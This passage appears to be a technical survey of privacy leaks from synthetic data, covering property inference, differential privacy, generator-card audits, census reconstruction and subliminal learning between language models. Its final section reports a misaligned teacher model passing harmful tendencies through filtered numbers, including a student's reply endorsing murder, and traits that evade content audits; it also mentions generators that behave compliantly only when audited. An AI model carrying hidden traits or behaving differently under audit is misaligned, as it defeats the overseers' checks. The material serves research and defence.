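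To find out whether a particular car model was in the training data, the attacker collects a few photographs of that car model and about 10,000 generated images. A neural network, trained to place images of the same car model close together, compares the two sets. The attacker adds up the highest similarities to get a score and uses shadow models to choose the threshold for answering "yes". Unlike a membership attack, this does not require a copy of any training image.

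The attack had AUCs of 0.95 to 0.97 for car models, although each target car model made up at most 0.1% of the training images. For general categories of objects, the AUCs were 0.81 to 0.98. When the property was a person's identity, they were only 0.62 to 0.64, and the attack found 2% to 4% of the people at a false positive rate of 1%. That last case is about an individual, since the attack tests whether any photograph of that person was in the data.

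Using a classifier to count the generated images of each car model was less effective, with an average AUC 0.18 lower. A rare property can leave traces in images that do not clearly show it. Larger training sets gave little protection. On the face data, increasing the set from 5,000 to 30,000 images made no significant difference to the attack on two of the three types of generator and only slightly weakened it on the third.

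### Why differential privacy leaves shares exposed

Differential privacy limits the effect of any one record, but the share of records with a given attribute depends on all of them. As with Mary's eight admissions, the guarantee weakens from ε to kε when k records change.

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 records and wants to hide whether its infection rate is 10% or 20%. Moving the share by 10 points changes 1,000 records, so the guarantee weakens to 1,000ε. With ε = 1, the inequality allows the probability of an output to differ by a factor of e<sup>1000</sup>, which is no limit at all. (If ε covers adding or removing a record, as in the definition given earlier, each change counts twice and the guarantee is 2,000ε.)

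A count released with ε = 1 is typically off by about one patient in the hospital's 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points, which is too little to hide the overall proportion. To get a guarantee of ε = 1 for 1,000 changed records, the hospital would need to release the count with ε = 0.001. The count would then typically be off by about 1,000 patients, enough to hide the true figure for every uncommon disease in the table. Chen and Ohrimenko tried this kind of group protection on their five statistics. At a total ε of 1, the combined error was about 1,540, although none of the true values could be much above 100.

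A small ε may happen to obscure the share of records with some property, especially in a small dataset, but differential privacy does not guarantee this. It does protect some facts about whether any record of a given kind exists. If only one patient received the experimental drug, the full guarantee covers whether anyone received it, and if five did, the guarantee weakens to 5ε.

### Deciding what counts as a leak

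A faithful generator is supposed to reproduce the proportions in its training data. Researchers studying infections need a synthetic table with the right infection rate, but that rate is what the hospital wants to keep confidential. The holdout records that help to identify leaks about individuals can't help to identify this leak, because they come from the same hospital and have about the same infection rate.

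Huang and colleagues accept that no useful model can hide every property of its training data. They argue that in practice only a few properties are confidential, and that these are often unrelated to the model's purpose. For example, a customer's income is irrelevant to a chatbot that answers service questions. This argument is less reassuring for synthetic data, because outsiders may want the data for purposes the hospital has not foreseen.

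An audit therefore needs a policy that states which facts are confidential, how precisely outsiders may know them and what outsiders already know. For example, the hospital could decide that nobody should be able to estimate its infection rate to within two points unless published figures already allow it. The auditor can then run the direct and shadow-model attacks and compare their errors with that of the best guess from published figures. To rule out coincidence, the auditor can retrain the generator on subsets of patients with different infection rates and check whether the estimate changes with the rate. The hospital can also declare in advance which statistics the generator may use.

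### Definitions and defences for dataset-level secrets

Several formal definitions start from such a policy. The most general is the Pufferfish framework. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) explains that it requires the data owner to specify what needs protection and models an attacker's beliefs as probability distributions over possible datasets. *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) notes that this flexibility makes the general framework hard to turn into working methods.

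Narrower definitions are easier to apply. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020), in *Attribute Privacy*, give the example of a hospital's mortality rate. They separate facts about the actual dataset, such as the share of last year's patients who died, from facts about the process behind it, such as a patient's underlying risk of death. Chen and Ohrimenko use a related definition called distribution privacy. The owner lists pairs of scenarios (θ<sub>i</sub>, θ<sub>j</sub>) that an attacker must not be able to tell apart, such as infection rates of 5% and 10%. For every such pair and every set S of outputs, the release M must satisfy

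$$\Pr[M\in S\mid\theta_i]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M\in S\mid\theta_j]+\delta .$$

This has the same form as differential privacy, but it compares two kinds of hospital instead of two datasets that differ in one patient. The simplest method adds noise in proportion to the difference in the average stay between the two scenarios. If the average stay is 6.0 days at an infection rate of 5% and 6.4 days at 10%, the noise added to the published average has a scale of 0.4/ε days. The guarantee assumes that the average varies around 6.0 days in the same way as it does around 6.4. Having more patients does not reduce the noise, because the two averages remain 0.4 days apart.

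In the experiments on groups of 100 people, this noise cut the accuracy of the income attack from 75% to nearly 50%, the level of random guessing, at ε = 0.1. But even at ε = 0.2, the version with the least error had a combined error of about 70 across the five statistics, so the protected figures were almost useless. At ε = 5 the error fell to 1.2, but the protection was much weaker. These methods also protect only a handful of statistics, while a synthetic table contains thousands of numbers that could reveal the secret.

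In *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed a method for releasing whole datasets. They point out that the noise in differential privacy usually averages out to zero, so an attacker can still estimate the mean. They measure risk as the chance that the best possible attacker guesses the secret statistic to within a chosen tolerance, and distortion as the distance between the real and released distributions.

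Their method divides the possible values of the secret into bins and releases data that fit a representative value of the bin containing the true one. Suppose the hospital uses bins four points wide and its true infection rate is 7.3%. It releases a table with a rate of 6%, so the attacker learns only that the true rate is between 4% and 8%. If all those values are equally likely, a guess has a 25% chance of being within half a point. Bins of eight points would halve that chance but could put the released rate four points from the truth instead of two. The researchers proved that, in the cases they analysed, this trade-off is usually within a factor of three of the best possible, provided the bins are small. The proofs assume that the data follow a known type of distribution.

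*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PropInfer by the same team, compares several defences for language models. Each tries to make the model write about men and women equally often, whatever their shares in the training data. Subsampling discards training records until half are about women and half about men. Temperature scaling changes the model's sampling temperature. DPO and GRPO train the model further, rewarding dialogues about whichever sex it writes about too rarely.

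The first two columns of figures give the attacks' errors in percentage points for models trained on full ChatDoctor dialogues. The last column gives accuracy on a separate set of medical calculations.

| Defence | Direct attack | Word frequency | Accuracy on calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 37.4% |
| Subsampling | 13.9 | 13.4 | 34.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 9.2 | 28.9 | 30.9% |
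| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 36.8% |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 37.0% |

Always answering 50% gives an error of about 13 points, so DPO and GRPO defeated the direct attack, but the word-frequency attack still recovered some information. After either kind of training, the frequency of "her" closely tracked the true share of women.

The evidence that these defences barely reduce usefulness is weaker than the table suggests. The ChatDoctor quality score was no higher after fine-tuning than before, so it could not detect much damage. Fine-tuning did improve performance on the calculation task, but the direct attack there was barely better than a constant guess even with no defence. No single experiment therefore tested whether a defence could provide strong protection while preserving usefulness.

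The main drawback for synthetic data is that the altered share is false. Researchers who use the hospital's notes to study women's health would need to know that the hospital had chosen the proportion of women. Such defences can also hide a bias that outsiders have good reason to look for. Zhou and colleagues suggest using property inference to check whether a generator's training data represented different groups fairly.

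### How much these leaks matter

Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that property inference poses no significant privacy risk. If an attacker discovers that a face generator was trained mainly on images of white men, this may embarrass the developer, but the attacker learns almost nothing about any particular man in the data. To learn a person's diagnosis, an attacker has to target that person's record. This argument fits the criterion behind differential privacy, since a hospital's infection rate would be practically the same without any one patient's record.

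But companies have secrets too. Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021), in *Property Inference from Poisoning*, imagine a firm that shares a spam filter trained on its internal emails. If outsiders can infer from the filter that the emails became more negative towards the end of a financial quarter, they may guess that results will be poor. Lin and colleagues mention a cloud provider that wants to hide its mix of servers. These examples don't contradict Domingo-Ferrer, who is writing about personal privacy, but they give data owners a reason to audit for such leaks.

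The risk grows when rivals pool their data. In experiments on classifiers, Chase and colleagues let an attacker contribute about 10% of the training records. With carefully designed records, the attacker could tell with over 90% accuracy whether a property was common or rare in everyone else's data. The experiments did not include attacks on synthetic data generators, but a hospital in a shared project should not assume that its partners can learn only what the project publishes.

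Facts about a dataset can also harm groups. Huang and colleagues point out that patients of a hospital known to treat many people with HIV may face stigma, even if nobody can tell which of them have it. Chen and Ohrimenko cite Lebanon, where the 1932 census revealed the balance between religious communities, a matter so sensitive that the country has not held a census since. Such harm can reach people who were never in the data, so a guarantee about individual records cannot prevent it. Publishers can prevent it only by deciding which totals to release.

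Property inference can also help attacks on individuals, though the evidence is modest. Zhou and colleagues used their estimate of the share of men to adjust a membership attack on a face generator, which raised its AUC from 0.52 to 0.61. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar adjustment for an image classifier, which raised the attack's accuracy from 63.1% to 66.9%. Their attack on a hidden attribute improved far more, from 50.0% to 89.4%, when they used the estimated share to balance the attack's training data. But that attacker had access to the classifier's internals, which someone with only a synthetic table does not have.

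The objection is weakest when a dataset covers few people, and Domingo-Ferrer makes an exception for this case. If a phone trains a model on its owner's health measurements, a property of the dataset is a property of the owner. A large release can also disclose facts about individuals when an accurate figure covers very few people, as with the hospital's only patient over 95.

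## Checking that a generator uses only approved statistics

A hospital that wants to keep a fact confidential, such as its infection rate, can decide in advance which statistics a generator may learn from its records. In *A Framework for Auditable Synthetic Data Generation*, Houssiau and colleagues present a test of whether anything besides these approved statistics affects the generator's output.

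### Safe statistics and the generator card

Safe statistics are facts about the real data that the owner is willing to release. They are often marginals, such as a table of age bands against treatments, but an owner could also approve only the mean and variance of a column. The framework has three steps:

1. Select: the hospital and the researchers agree on safe statistics that are detailed enough for a planned analysis. They do this before looking at the data.
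2. Generate: either side, or a third party, builds a generator that relies only on those statistics.
3. Audit: the hospital runs the generator on specially constructed datasets to test whether it uses anything else.

MST also selects statistics, but it uses the real records to choose them. Its choice can therefore reveal something about those records, for example that two columns are strongly related.

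The framework suits researchers who will never see the real records. They use the synthetic data to design their analysis, and the hospital then runs the finished code once on the real data.

The generator card records the agreement. It contains the list of safe statistics, their values in the real data, and the generator itself. If the hospital adds noise to the statistics for extra protection, it should leave the exact values out of any public version of the card.

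Let R be the real dataset, φ(D) the safe statistics of a dataset D, and G(D) the probability distribution of the generator's output when it runs on D. The card is true if

$$G(D)=G(R)\quad\text{for every } D \text{ with } \phi(D)=\phi(R).$$

The generator must produce the same distribution of outputs for any two datasets with the same safe statistics. Nobody who sees the synthetic data can then distinguish the hospital's records from any other records with those statistics. This also protects secrets about the dataset as a whole, unless the safe statistics reveal them.

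### An example with two columns

Suppose the hospital's table has two yes-or-no columns, one for surgery and one for infection. The hospital approves the share of patients who had surgery and the share who caught an infection, both 50%, but no statistic relating the two.

The auditor builds two datasets with these shares. In the first, the columns always agree, so every surgical patient caught an infection and nobody else did. In the second, they always disagree. The table shows what two generators produce from them, ignoring random variation.

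| | Both | Surgery only | Infection only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Second dataset | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Honest generator, from either dataset | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Generator that uses the link, from the first | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Generator that uses the link, from the second | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The honest generator uses only the two shares and treats the columns as independent, so it puts 25% in each cell. The card does not require 25%. A generator that always put 40% in the first cell would be less accurate but equally honest, because its output would not depend on the link between the columns.

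The auditor uses such extreme datasets because they make small violations easier to detect. Suppose a generator passes on only 4% of the link, so that it produces "both" in 26% of rows when given the first dataset and 24% when given the second. With ten runs of 1,000 rows on each dataset, chance typically moves the difference between the two averages by about 0.6 points, so a gap of 2 points is unlikely to be due to chance. If the datasets had differed by 5 points instead of 50, the gap would have been 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

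### The full audit

With two columns, the auditor can change only one thing while keeping the safe statistics fixed, which is how often the columns agree. A third yes-or-no column raises the number of independent changes to four: the link between each of the three pairs, and a pattern that involves all three columns at once. Houssiau and colleagues call these changes directions. A real table has far too many directions to test one by one, so the audit first looks for the most suspicious one:

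1. The auditor picks a random direction, which changes many unapproved statistics at once. Starting from a dataset that matches the card, the auditor moves as far as possible both ways, until some count would fall below zero. This gives two extremal datasets with the same safe statistics.
2. The auditor runs the generator K times on each.
3. The auditor measures how much the average output differs between the two datasets in every unapproved direction, and combines these differences into one critical direction.
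4. The auditor builds a new pair of extremal datasets, this time along the critical direction.
5. The auditor runs the generator K more times on each of these.
6. A t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the variation among runs, shows whether the outputs differ by more than chance would explain.

For the third step, let b<sub>i</sub> be the unapproved directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and let c<sub>i</sub> be the difference in average output along b<sub>i</sub>. The critical direction is

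$$\beta^{*}=\frac{\sum_i c_i\,b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}} .$$

Suppose the hospital adds a column for patients over 60, and the four differences are 0.12 for surgery and infection, 0.01 for surgery and age, −0.01 for infection and age, and 0 for the three-way pattern. The critical direction then consists almost entirely of the link between surgery and infection, which has a weight of 0.99. The new datasets vary that link as much as possible.

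The fifth step uses fresh runs to prevent false alarms. If the generator uses only approved statistics, the differences in the third step are due to chance, but the critical direction is the one in which they add up. With 448 directions and equal random variation in each, the difference along the critical direction would be about √448, or 21, times as large as in a typical direction. A t-test on the same runs would therefore wrongly flag almost every such generator.

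The auditor can do all of this without the patients' records by starting from a constructed dataset that matches the card. However, rounding to whole records must not change the safe statistics, or a generator that uses only those statistics could fail.

### The census experiment

Houssiau and colleagues tested the audit on the same sample of about 570,000 UK census records that Yao and colleagues used for their distance checks. Before publishing the sample for teaching, ONS removed names and addresses and reduced the detail, for example by giving each person's location only as a region.

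The researchers imagined three analyses:

- Gender gap: an analyst compares the shares of men and women among economically active people in each occupation. The safe statistics are the two-way tables of economic activity, occupation and sex.
- Social grade: an analyst predicts social grade from ethnic group, country of birth and family composition. The safe statistics are the three-way table of those characteristics and a two-way table of each against social grade.
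- Health: an analyst predicts health from age, marital status, occupation, industry, region and working hours. The safe statistics are all the two-way tables of these seven columns.

The researchers used two generators that can work from a fixed list of tables. Iterative proportional fitting (IPF) repeatedly adjusts the shares of all possible combinations of values until they match every approved table. Private-PGM fits a more compact statistical model to the tables, so it can handle more columns. The honest versions used only the approved tables, while the dishonest versions also used a forbidden one: the full three-way table for the gender gap, the full four-way table for social grade, and a three-way table of marital status, occupation and working hours for health. The researchers also audited synthpop, which models each column from the previous ones and is not limited to the approved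 tables.

The next table gives the p-values, which are the probabilities of differences at least this large if the generator is honest.

| Generator | Gender gap | Social grade | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPF, honest | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IPF, dishonest | 8.9 × 10<sup>−34</sup> | 2.9 × 10<sup>−37</sup> | 5.7 × 10<sup>−35</sup> |
| Private-PGM, honest | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Private-PGM, dishonest | 5.4 × 10<sup>−66</sup> | 3.0 × 10<sup>−69</sup> | 2.3 × 10<sup>−33</sup> |
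| synthpop | 5.1 × 10<sup>−35</sup> | 3.9 × 10<sup>−38</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>−34</sup> |

The paper's results table labels the second generator MST, but the text describes Private-PGM. The label is almost certainly a mistake, because the paper also explains that MST uses the data to choose its tables and so cannot satisfy the card's requirement.

The audit classified every generator correctly, but the test was easy because each dishonest version used an entire forbidden table. The results therefore do not show how small a violation the audit can detect. Six honest results are also too few to measure the rate of false alarms. An audit that wrongly failed 20% of honest generators would still pass all six about a quarter of the time.

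### The usefulness of restricted data

The researchers also measured how well each generator's synthetic data worked for the three analyses. The first column of figures shows the typical error in the gender gap, in percentage points. The other two show the accuracy of models trained on the synthetic data and tested on real people's data. MST, PrivBayes and PATEGAN ran with ε = 1000, so privacy noise had little effect on their results.

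| Data source | Gender gap error | Accuracy, social grade | Accuracy, health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | – | 34.1% | 44.1% |
| IPF | 4.8 | 34.1% | 43.4% |
| Private-PGM | 4.9 | 34.1% | 43.8% |
| synthpop | 0.5 | 34.1% | 43.7% |
| MST | 8.7 | 31.2% | 25.8% |
| CTGAN | 17.0 | 28.8% | 32.9% |
| PrivBayes | 28.4 | 31.2% | 21.5% |
| PATEGAN | 57.0 | 20.5% | 21.0% |

Models trained on data from the two restricted generators predicted social grade and health almost as well as models trained on the real data. The restricted generators' data also gave a more realistic estimate of a model's accuracy than PATEGAN's did. An analyst who tested the health model on PATEGAN's synthetic data would have expected an accuracy of 46%, more than twice the true figure.

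But the comparison favours the restricted generators. They modelled only the three to seven columns that each analysis needed, while the general-purpose generators had to model the whole table. Houssiau and colleagues acknowledge that the latter would be more useful across a wider range of tasks. The social grade result also follows partly from the researchers' choice of safe statistics, which contain everything the planned model can use.

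The gender gap shows most clearly how the restriction reduces accuracy, because it depends on three columns at once and the approved tables cover only two at a time. Its error under synthpop was about a tenth of that under IPF and Private-PGM, even though synthpop modelled the whole table, because synthpop could use the three-way relationship. An owner who refuses to approve that relationship has to accept a less accurate estimate of the gap.

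The card audit does not test whether a generator is useful. Opoku and Banahene (2026) note in *AuditLock* that a generator can use only approved statistics and still be useless for the planned analysis.

### What a pass can miss

A failed audit is strong evidence that the card is false. The method assumes that unapproved statistics affect the output roughly linearly, but it uses this assumption only to guide the search. If the fresh runs show a clear difference between datasets with the same safe statistics, the generator must be using something else. This proves that the agreement was broken, but it doesn't prove that a patient was harmed, because the extra statistic may be harmless.

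Like a low bound on ε, a pass does not prove that the generator is compliant. In the health application, there were about 1.6 million unapproved directions, and the researchers searched only those spanned by 1,000 randomly chosen statistics. All 1,000 came from three-way tables, and so did the planted violation. Suppose a generator had instead learned that, in every record, an even number of four yes-or-no columns are "yes". Any three of those columns could look like independent coin tosses, in which case a search of three-way tables would miss the pattern.

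The t-test also compares only averages. In the surgery example, a generator could produce 25% "both" in every run on the first dataset, but 50% in half of its runs on the second and 0% in the rest. The average would be 25% for each dataset, so the generator would pass. Yet a release with 50% or 0% would reveal that the data came from the second dataset. Comparing the spread of the results as well as their averages would detect this difference.

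The auditor also tests the generator on artificial datasets, which can miss copying that would happen with real data. A neural network might copy a patient with an unusual combination of details, but the extremal datasets might contain nothing similar. A dishonest developer could write software that recognises implausible data and keeps to the approved statistics only in that case. Starting from the real records makes the test datasets somewhat more realistic, but the auditor still has to make them extreme.

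The paper prints K, the number of runs per dataset, as "10 10", probably a misprint for 10. If so, the four datasets require 40 runs, far fewer than the 1,200 in Scassola and colleagues' shadow-model attack. Forty runs are manageable for a generator that fits tables in minutes, but would take 80 days on one graphics processor for a slow generator such as RelDiff.

### When approved statistics expose people

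Approved statistics can reveal private information even if the card is true. For example, the hospital might approve two tables about the four training patients in the distance-check example, one of age against district and one of district against diagnosis. The first shows that the only patient from the East district is in their 30s, and the second shows that this patient has Fabry disease. Together they reveal patient D's age, district and diagnosis, although neither table contains all three. A generator that uses only these tables would still pass the audit.

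The card guarantees that an attacker cannot use a release to distinguish between datasets with the same safe statistics. But if every such dataset contains a patient in their 30s from the East district with Fabry disease, the attacker can be certain that the real one does too.

Published statistics can reveal individual records. The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for single blocks. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) reports that 34 of the 180 sets of tables were enough to reconstruct every person's record (block, sex, age, race and ethnicity) in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker could use published data alone to confirm that these reconstructions were correct.

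Publishing less does not necessarily prevent this. In *Generate-then-Verify*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied the census tables on households, which have ten columns and leave many possible datasets for each block. For every block, their program generates up to 100 datasets that fit the published counts and lists the claims that are true in all of them. It then searches for another dataset that fits the counts but in which one of these claims is false. If none exists, the claim must be true.

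No published table combined more than four columns, and the program could not fully reconstruct any block tested. But it could single out at least one household with certainty on eight columns in about 40% of blocks, and on six columns in over 80%. One such household, in Baldwin County, Alabama, was a white Hispanic woman aged 65 to 75 who lived alone and owned her home without a mortgage. The real census records are confidential, so the researchers used artificial substitutes released by the Census Bureau. The blocks were small, typically around ten households, so large tables for a whole hospital should be safer.

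An attacker who accepts some uncertainty can learn more. In *DeSIA*, Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025) attacked releases with fewer published counts than people. Their attacker knew everything about the target except one sensitive value. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack had a true positive rate of 14%. The researchers had assigned the sensitive values at random, so the attacker could not have guessed them from general patterns.

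The same weakness affects synthetic data that preserve tables accurately. Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher (2023), in *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data*, assume an attacker who knows every column except one for everyone in the real data. The attacker counts the "yes" answers in various groups of synthetic records, then looks for the set of real people's answers that best fits these counts.

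Suppose the attacker wants to know which of three patients had an infection: A, in their 40s from the North; B, in their 60s from the South; or C, in their 60s from the North. From the scaled synthetic data, the attacker estimates 1.1 infections among patients in their 60s and 0.1 among those from the North. These estimates best fit the case where only B had an infection.

With many such counts, the attack was up to 94.8% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. It also worked on records that were not outliers, and it was more effective when more synthetic data was released. Annamalai and colleagues found that synthetic data could be both well protected and reasonably useful only in very specific settings, with a differentially private generator.

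The hospital therefore needs to assess its approved tables together. It can merge categories, leave out small counts or add noise before giving the tables to the generator. *It does what it says on the tin* (2026), a later paper that cites the framework, is about synthetic data made from coarsened tables.

### Approved statistics in practice

The closest real project used the same basic idea without the card audit. ONS Data Science Campus' *Synthesising the linked 2011 Census and deaths dataset while preserving its confidentiality* describes how ONS and the Alan Turing Institute made a synthetic version of about 55 million census records linked to deaths. MST selected two-way tables to preserve, and the data owners reviewed diagrams of the selection and could add or remove tables. Unlike the framework, this process used the data before people agreed on the list, but MST made its selection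 with differential privacy.

The owners also required noise with a standard deviation of at least 10 in each cell, because ONS rules for publishing such data altered counts as high as ten in some contexts. An ε of 6.35 would have met this condition, but larger values of ε hardly improved the data. The team therefore chose ε = 1, which gave a standard deviation of about 56.

The result shows why a list of statistics should be chosen for a particular use. The synthetic data gave fairly accurate life expectancies for each sex and ethnic group, but the gaps between groups were unreliable. Preserving the gaps explicitly would have required a six-way table, which was too large for MST. This mattered less for the main planned use, which was to let researchers become familiar with the data before they have full access (ONS Data Science Campus, *Enabling Data Access through Privacy Preserving Synthetic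 Data*).

Other projects control what the generator receives instead of testing it afterwards. Health Data Insight's *Synthetic data generation method* describes the Simulacrum, a synthetic dataset of English cancer patients built from summaries of at least 50 patient records each. This minimum reduces the risk of exposing a patient, but overlapping summaries can still do so. If one summary covers 51 patients and another covers 50 of them, subtracting the second from the first reveals the remaining patient's details.

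NHS Digital's *artificial data generator* uses two separate programs. The first extracts summary statistics from the real records and suppresses small numbers. Staff check these statistics for personal information, and a senior manager signs them off. The second program generates artificial records from the approved statistics and has no permission to read the real ones. It samples each column separately, so the output is realistic enough for testing software but not for studying how treatments relate to outcomes.

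A hospital could use the same separation with richer tables. IPF and Private-PGM need only the tables, so the hospital can calculate them itself and never give the generator a patient record. If the separation works, only the approved tables can affect the output, which is a stronger assurance than passing an audit. The audit is most useful when the hospital relies on software that takes in whole records but is supposed to use only certain tables, because a programming error or an undocumented feature could let other information through.

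## Model traits passed on through generated data

A generator card limits what the real records can contribute to synthetic data, but a language model also adds traits of its own to the text it writes. These traits, such as the preference for owls mentioned at the start, can pass to a model trained on the text, even if the text has nothing to do with them. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

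Membership attacks and searches for copied details will miss this leak because it is a trait of the generating model, not a person's record. Differential privacy does not prevent it either, because the trait usually comes from the model's earlier training or its instructions and does not depend on any one patient's record.

### Numbers that carry a preference

The best-known experiments are by Cloud and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026. The main one had five steps:

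1. The researchers told GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, that it loved owls. This was the teacher.
2. The teacher wrote sequences of numbers.
3. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait.
4. They trained another copy of GPT-4.1, the student, on the remaining numbers, without telling it anything about owls.
5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models named the teacher model's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. Students whose teacher had no favourite named that animal or tree 12% of the time. The preference also passed through computer code.

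Another teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. Its student gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* takes its title from the student's reply to a user who was fed up with her husband. Such examples show that the trait can pass through numbers, but not how often the student gave harmful answers.

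Cloud and colleagues tried to detect the preference in the numbers by having other language models judge the data and by putting hundreds or thousands of examples into a model's prompt. Neither method identified the trait, as Hadley and Gultepe (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. An auditor who inspected the content of such a dataset would therefore pass it.

### Why a shared starting model matters

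The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this, and *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) gives a version of the underlying calculation.

Suppose both models start with the same parameters, and acquiring the trait changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. For any prompt, the teacher's output then changes by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each parameter affects each output. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, it moves in the direction J<sup>T</sup>JΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

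$$\Delta^{T}\left(J^{T}J\,\Delta\right)=\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2}\;\ge\;0 .$$

The student's step can be at right angles to the teacher's change but cannot point away from it. The calculation does not depend on the prompt's subject.

Suppose a model has two parameters, both equal to 1. Their sum determines the numbers it writes, and the first parameter alone sets the strength of its preference for owls. Training a teacher copy to prefer owls changes its parameters to 1.2 and 1.1, which raises the sum from 2.0 to 2.3. A student that starts with the original parameters and learns to match the teacher's sum will raise both equally, to 1.15, which also strengthens its preference for owls. In an unrelated model, that preference might depend on the difference between the two parameters, which the same training would leave unchanged.

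The theorem covers only one small training step, so it does not show how much of a trait a student will acquire over a full training run. Other evidence also suggests that the signal depends on quirks the teacher and student share. When Hadley and Gultepe added the same random noise to both models' parameters, the effect became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times stronger in Llama 3.1 8B. If the numbers had carried a meaningful association with the animal, the noise should have weakened it.

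*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters. LoRA cannot be the whole explanation, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found the effect after training all the parameters of a small model, Pythia-160M.

### Faithful paraphrases

A hospital is more likely to release rewritten notes than lists of numbers. Gisler and colleagues tested paraphrased text, using GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. They told the teacher to love an animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A second language model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1. They also removed paraphrases containing words connected with the animal, then trained the student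 on 10,000 of the rest.

The table shows how much more often the student named the animal than did a student trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. For the last column, the teacher paraphrased sentences hostile to its favourite animal, such as one saying that dolphins are vicious bullies.

| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Hostile sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
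| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | – |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | – |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | – |

The hostile content made almost no difference to the rise in the student's preference for the animal. Frequent mention of the animal does not explain the rise, because hostile sentences paraphrased by a neutral teacher did not significantly change the student's preference. That control also shows a weakness in the test. Training on a thousand insults to dolphins did not make the student like them less, so the content did little to counteract the trait. Text that does weaken a student's preference might still block the trait from being passed on.

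The effect also varied widely between animals, and Gisler and colleagues tested hostile sentences only for the two animals that had already shown strong effects. Still, a paraphrase can be accurate in every detail and carry a preference of the model that wrote it, so checking the hospital's rewritten notes against the originals would not reveal such a preference.

### Looking for the trait in the data

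The data differ statistically from what a neutral model would write. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher used each number, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In Pythia models, these sequences passed on 40% to 92% of the original effect. In OLMo models the figure was only 5% to 36%, so the order or context of the numbers must matter more in those models. An auditor with a neutral sample from the same model could notice unusual frequencies, but could not tell from them which trait was the cause.

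Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found a way to name the trait before anyone trains on the data. It applies when a written instruction gave the teacher its trait. On average, the teacher's data are more probable under that instruction than under any other, so the auditor searches for the instruction that best predicts them:

1. The auditor puts a string of artificial tokens where the instruction would go and adjusts them until the model predicts the data as well as possible.
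2. The auditor asks the model to express those tokens in words.
3. The auditor scores each suggested sentence by how well it predicts the data, keeps the best and extends them sentence by sentence.

The method recovered 20 instructions from number sequences generated by teacher models that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and 18 of the instructions named the right animal. Seven standard prompt-search methods never identified it. The auditor needs the parameters of the model the teacher started from. The mathematical argument assumes unfiltered data, although the method worked on filtered sequences. The method also recovered traits from datasets that had no effect on the student, so finding a trait in the data does not show that a student will learn it.

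Hadley and Gultepe compared training gradients with known trait directions. For each of 55 animals, they recorded the model's internal activations when it was asked about that animal and subtracted the average over all the animals, which gave a direction representing that animal. They gave a teacher model a preference for cats by adding the cat direction to its activations while it wrote numbers. They then calculated the gradient on those numbers, which shows how training on them would change an unmodified copy of the model.

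The gradients clearly lined up with the right animal's direction in Gemma, but the match was weaker in Llama. When the researchers instead gave the teacher its preference through a written instruction, they found no match in either model. The activations showed no sign of the preference, even for teachers whose gradients revealed it.

The auditor also needs a list of candidate directions in advance. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that they probably would not have identified the traits without one. Their method could check a dataset for a few suspected traits, but Hu and colleagues' method is more useful when the auditor does not know which traits to suspect.

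### Comparing several datasets from one model

An unknown trait may also be detectable as the one thing several datasets share. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, October 2026) uses this idea in a method called STIFLE. The auditor collects datasets that the same teacher model generated for different tasks, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the starting model on each, and records how the parameters change.

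Every dataset should push the parameters towards the trait by about the same amount, while the push towards any particular skill should vary from task to task. The method therefore favours directions that are consistent, even if they are small. If Δ̄ is the average change and S is the matrix of how the changes vary and covary between datasets, the estimated trait direction is proportional to

$$S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}.$$

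When the trait and the skill vary independently, this divides the average push in each direction by its variance. Here is an invented example with three datasets:

| Direction | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Average | Variance | Average ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Skill | 1 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 10.67 | 0.47 |

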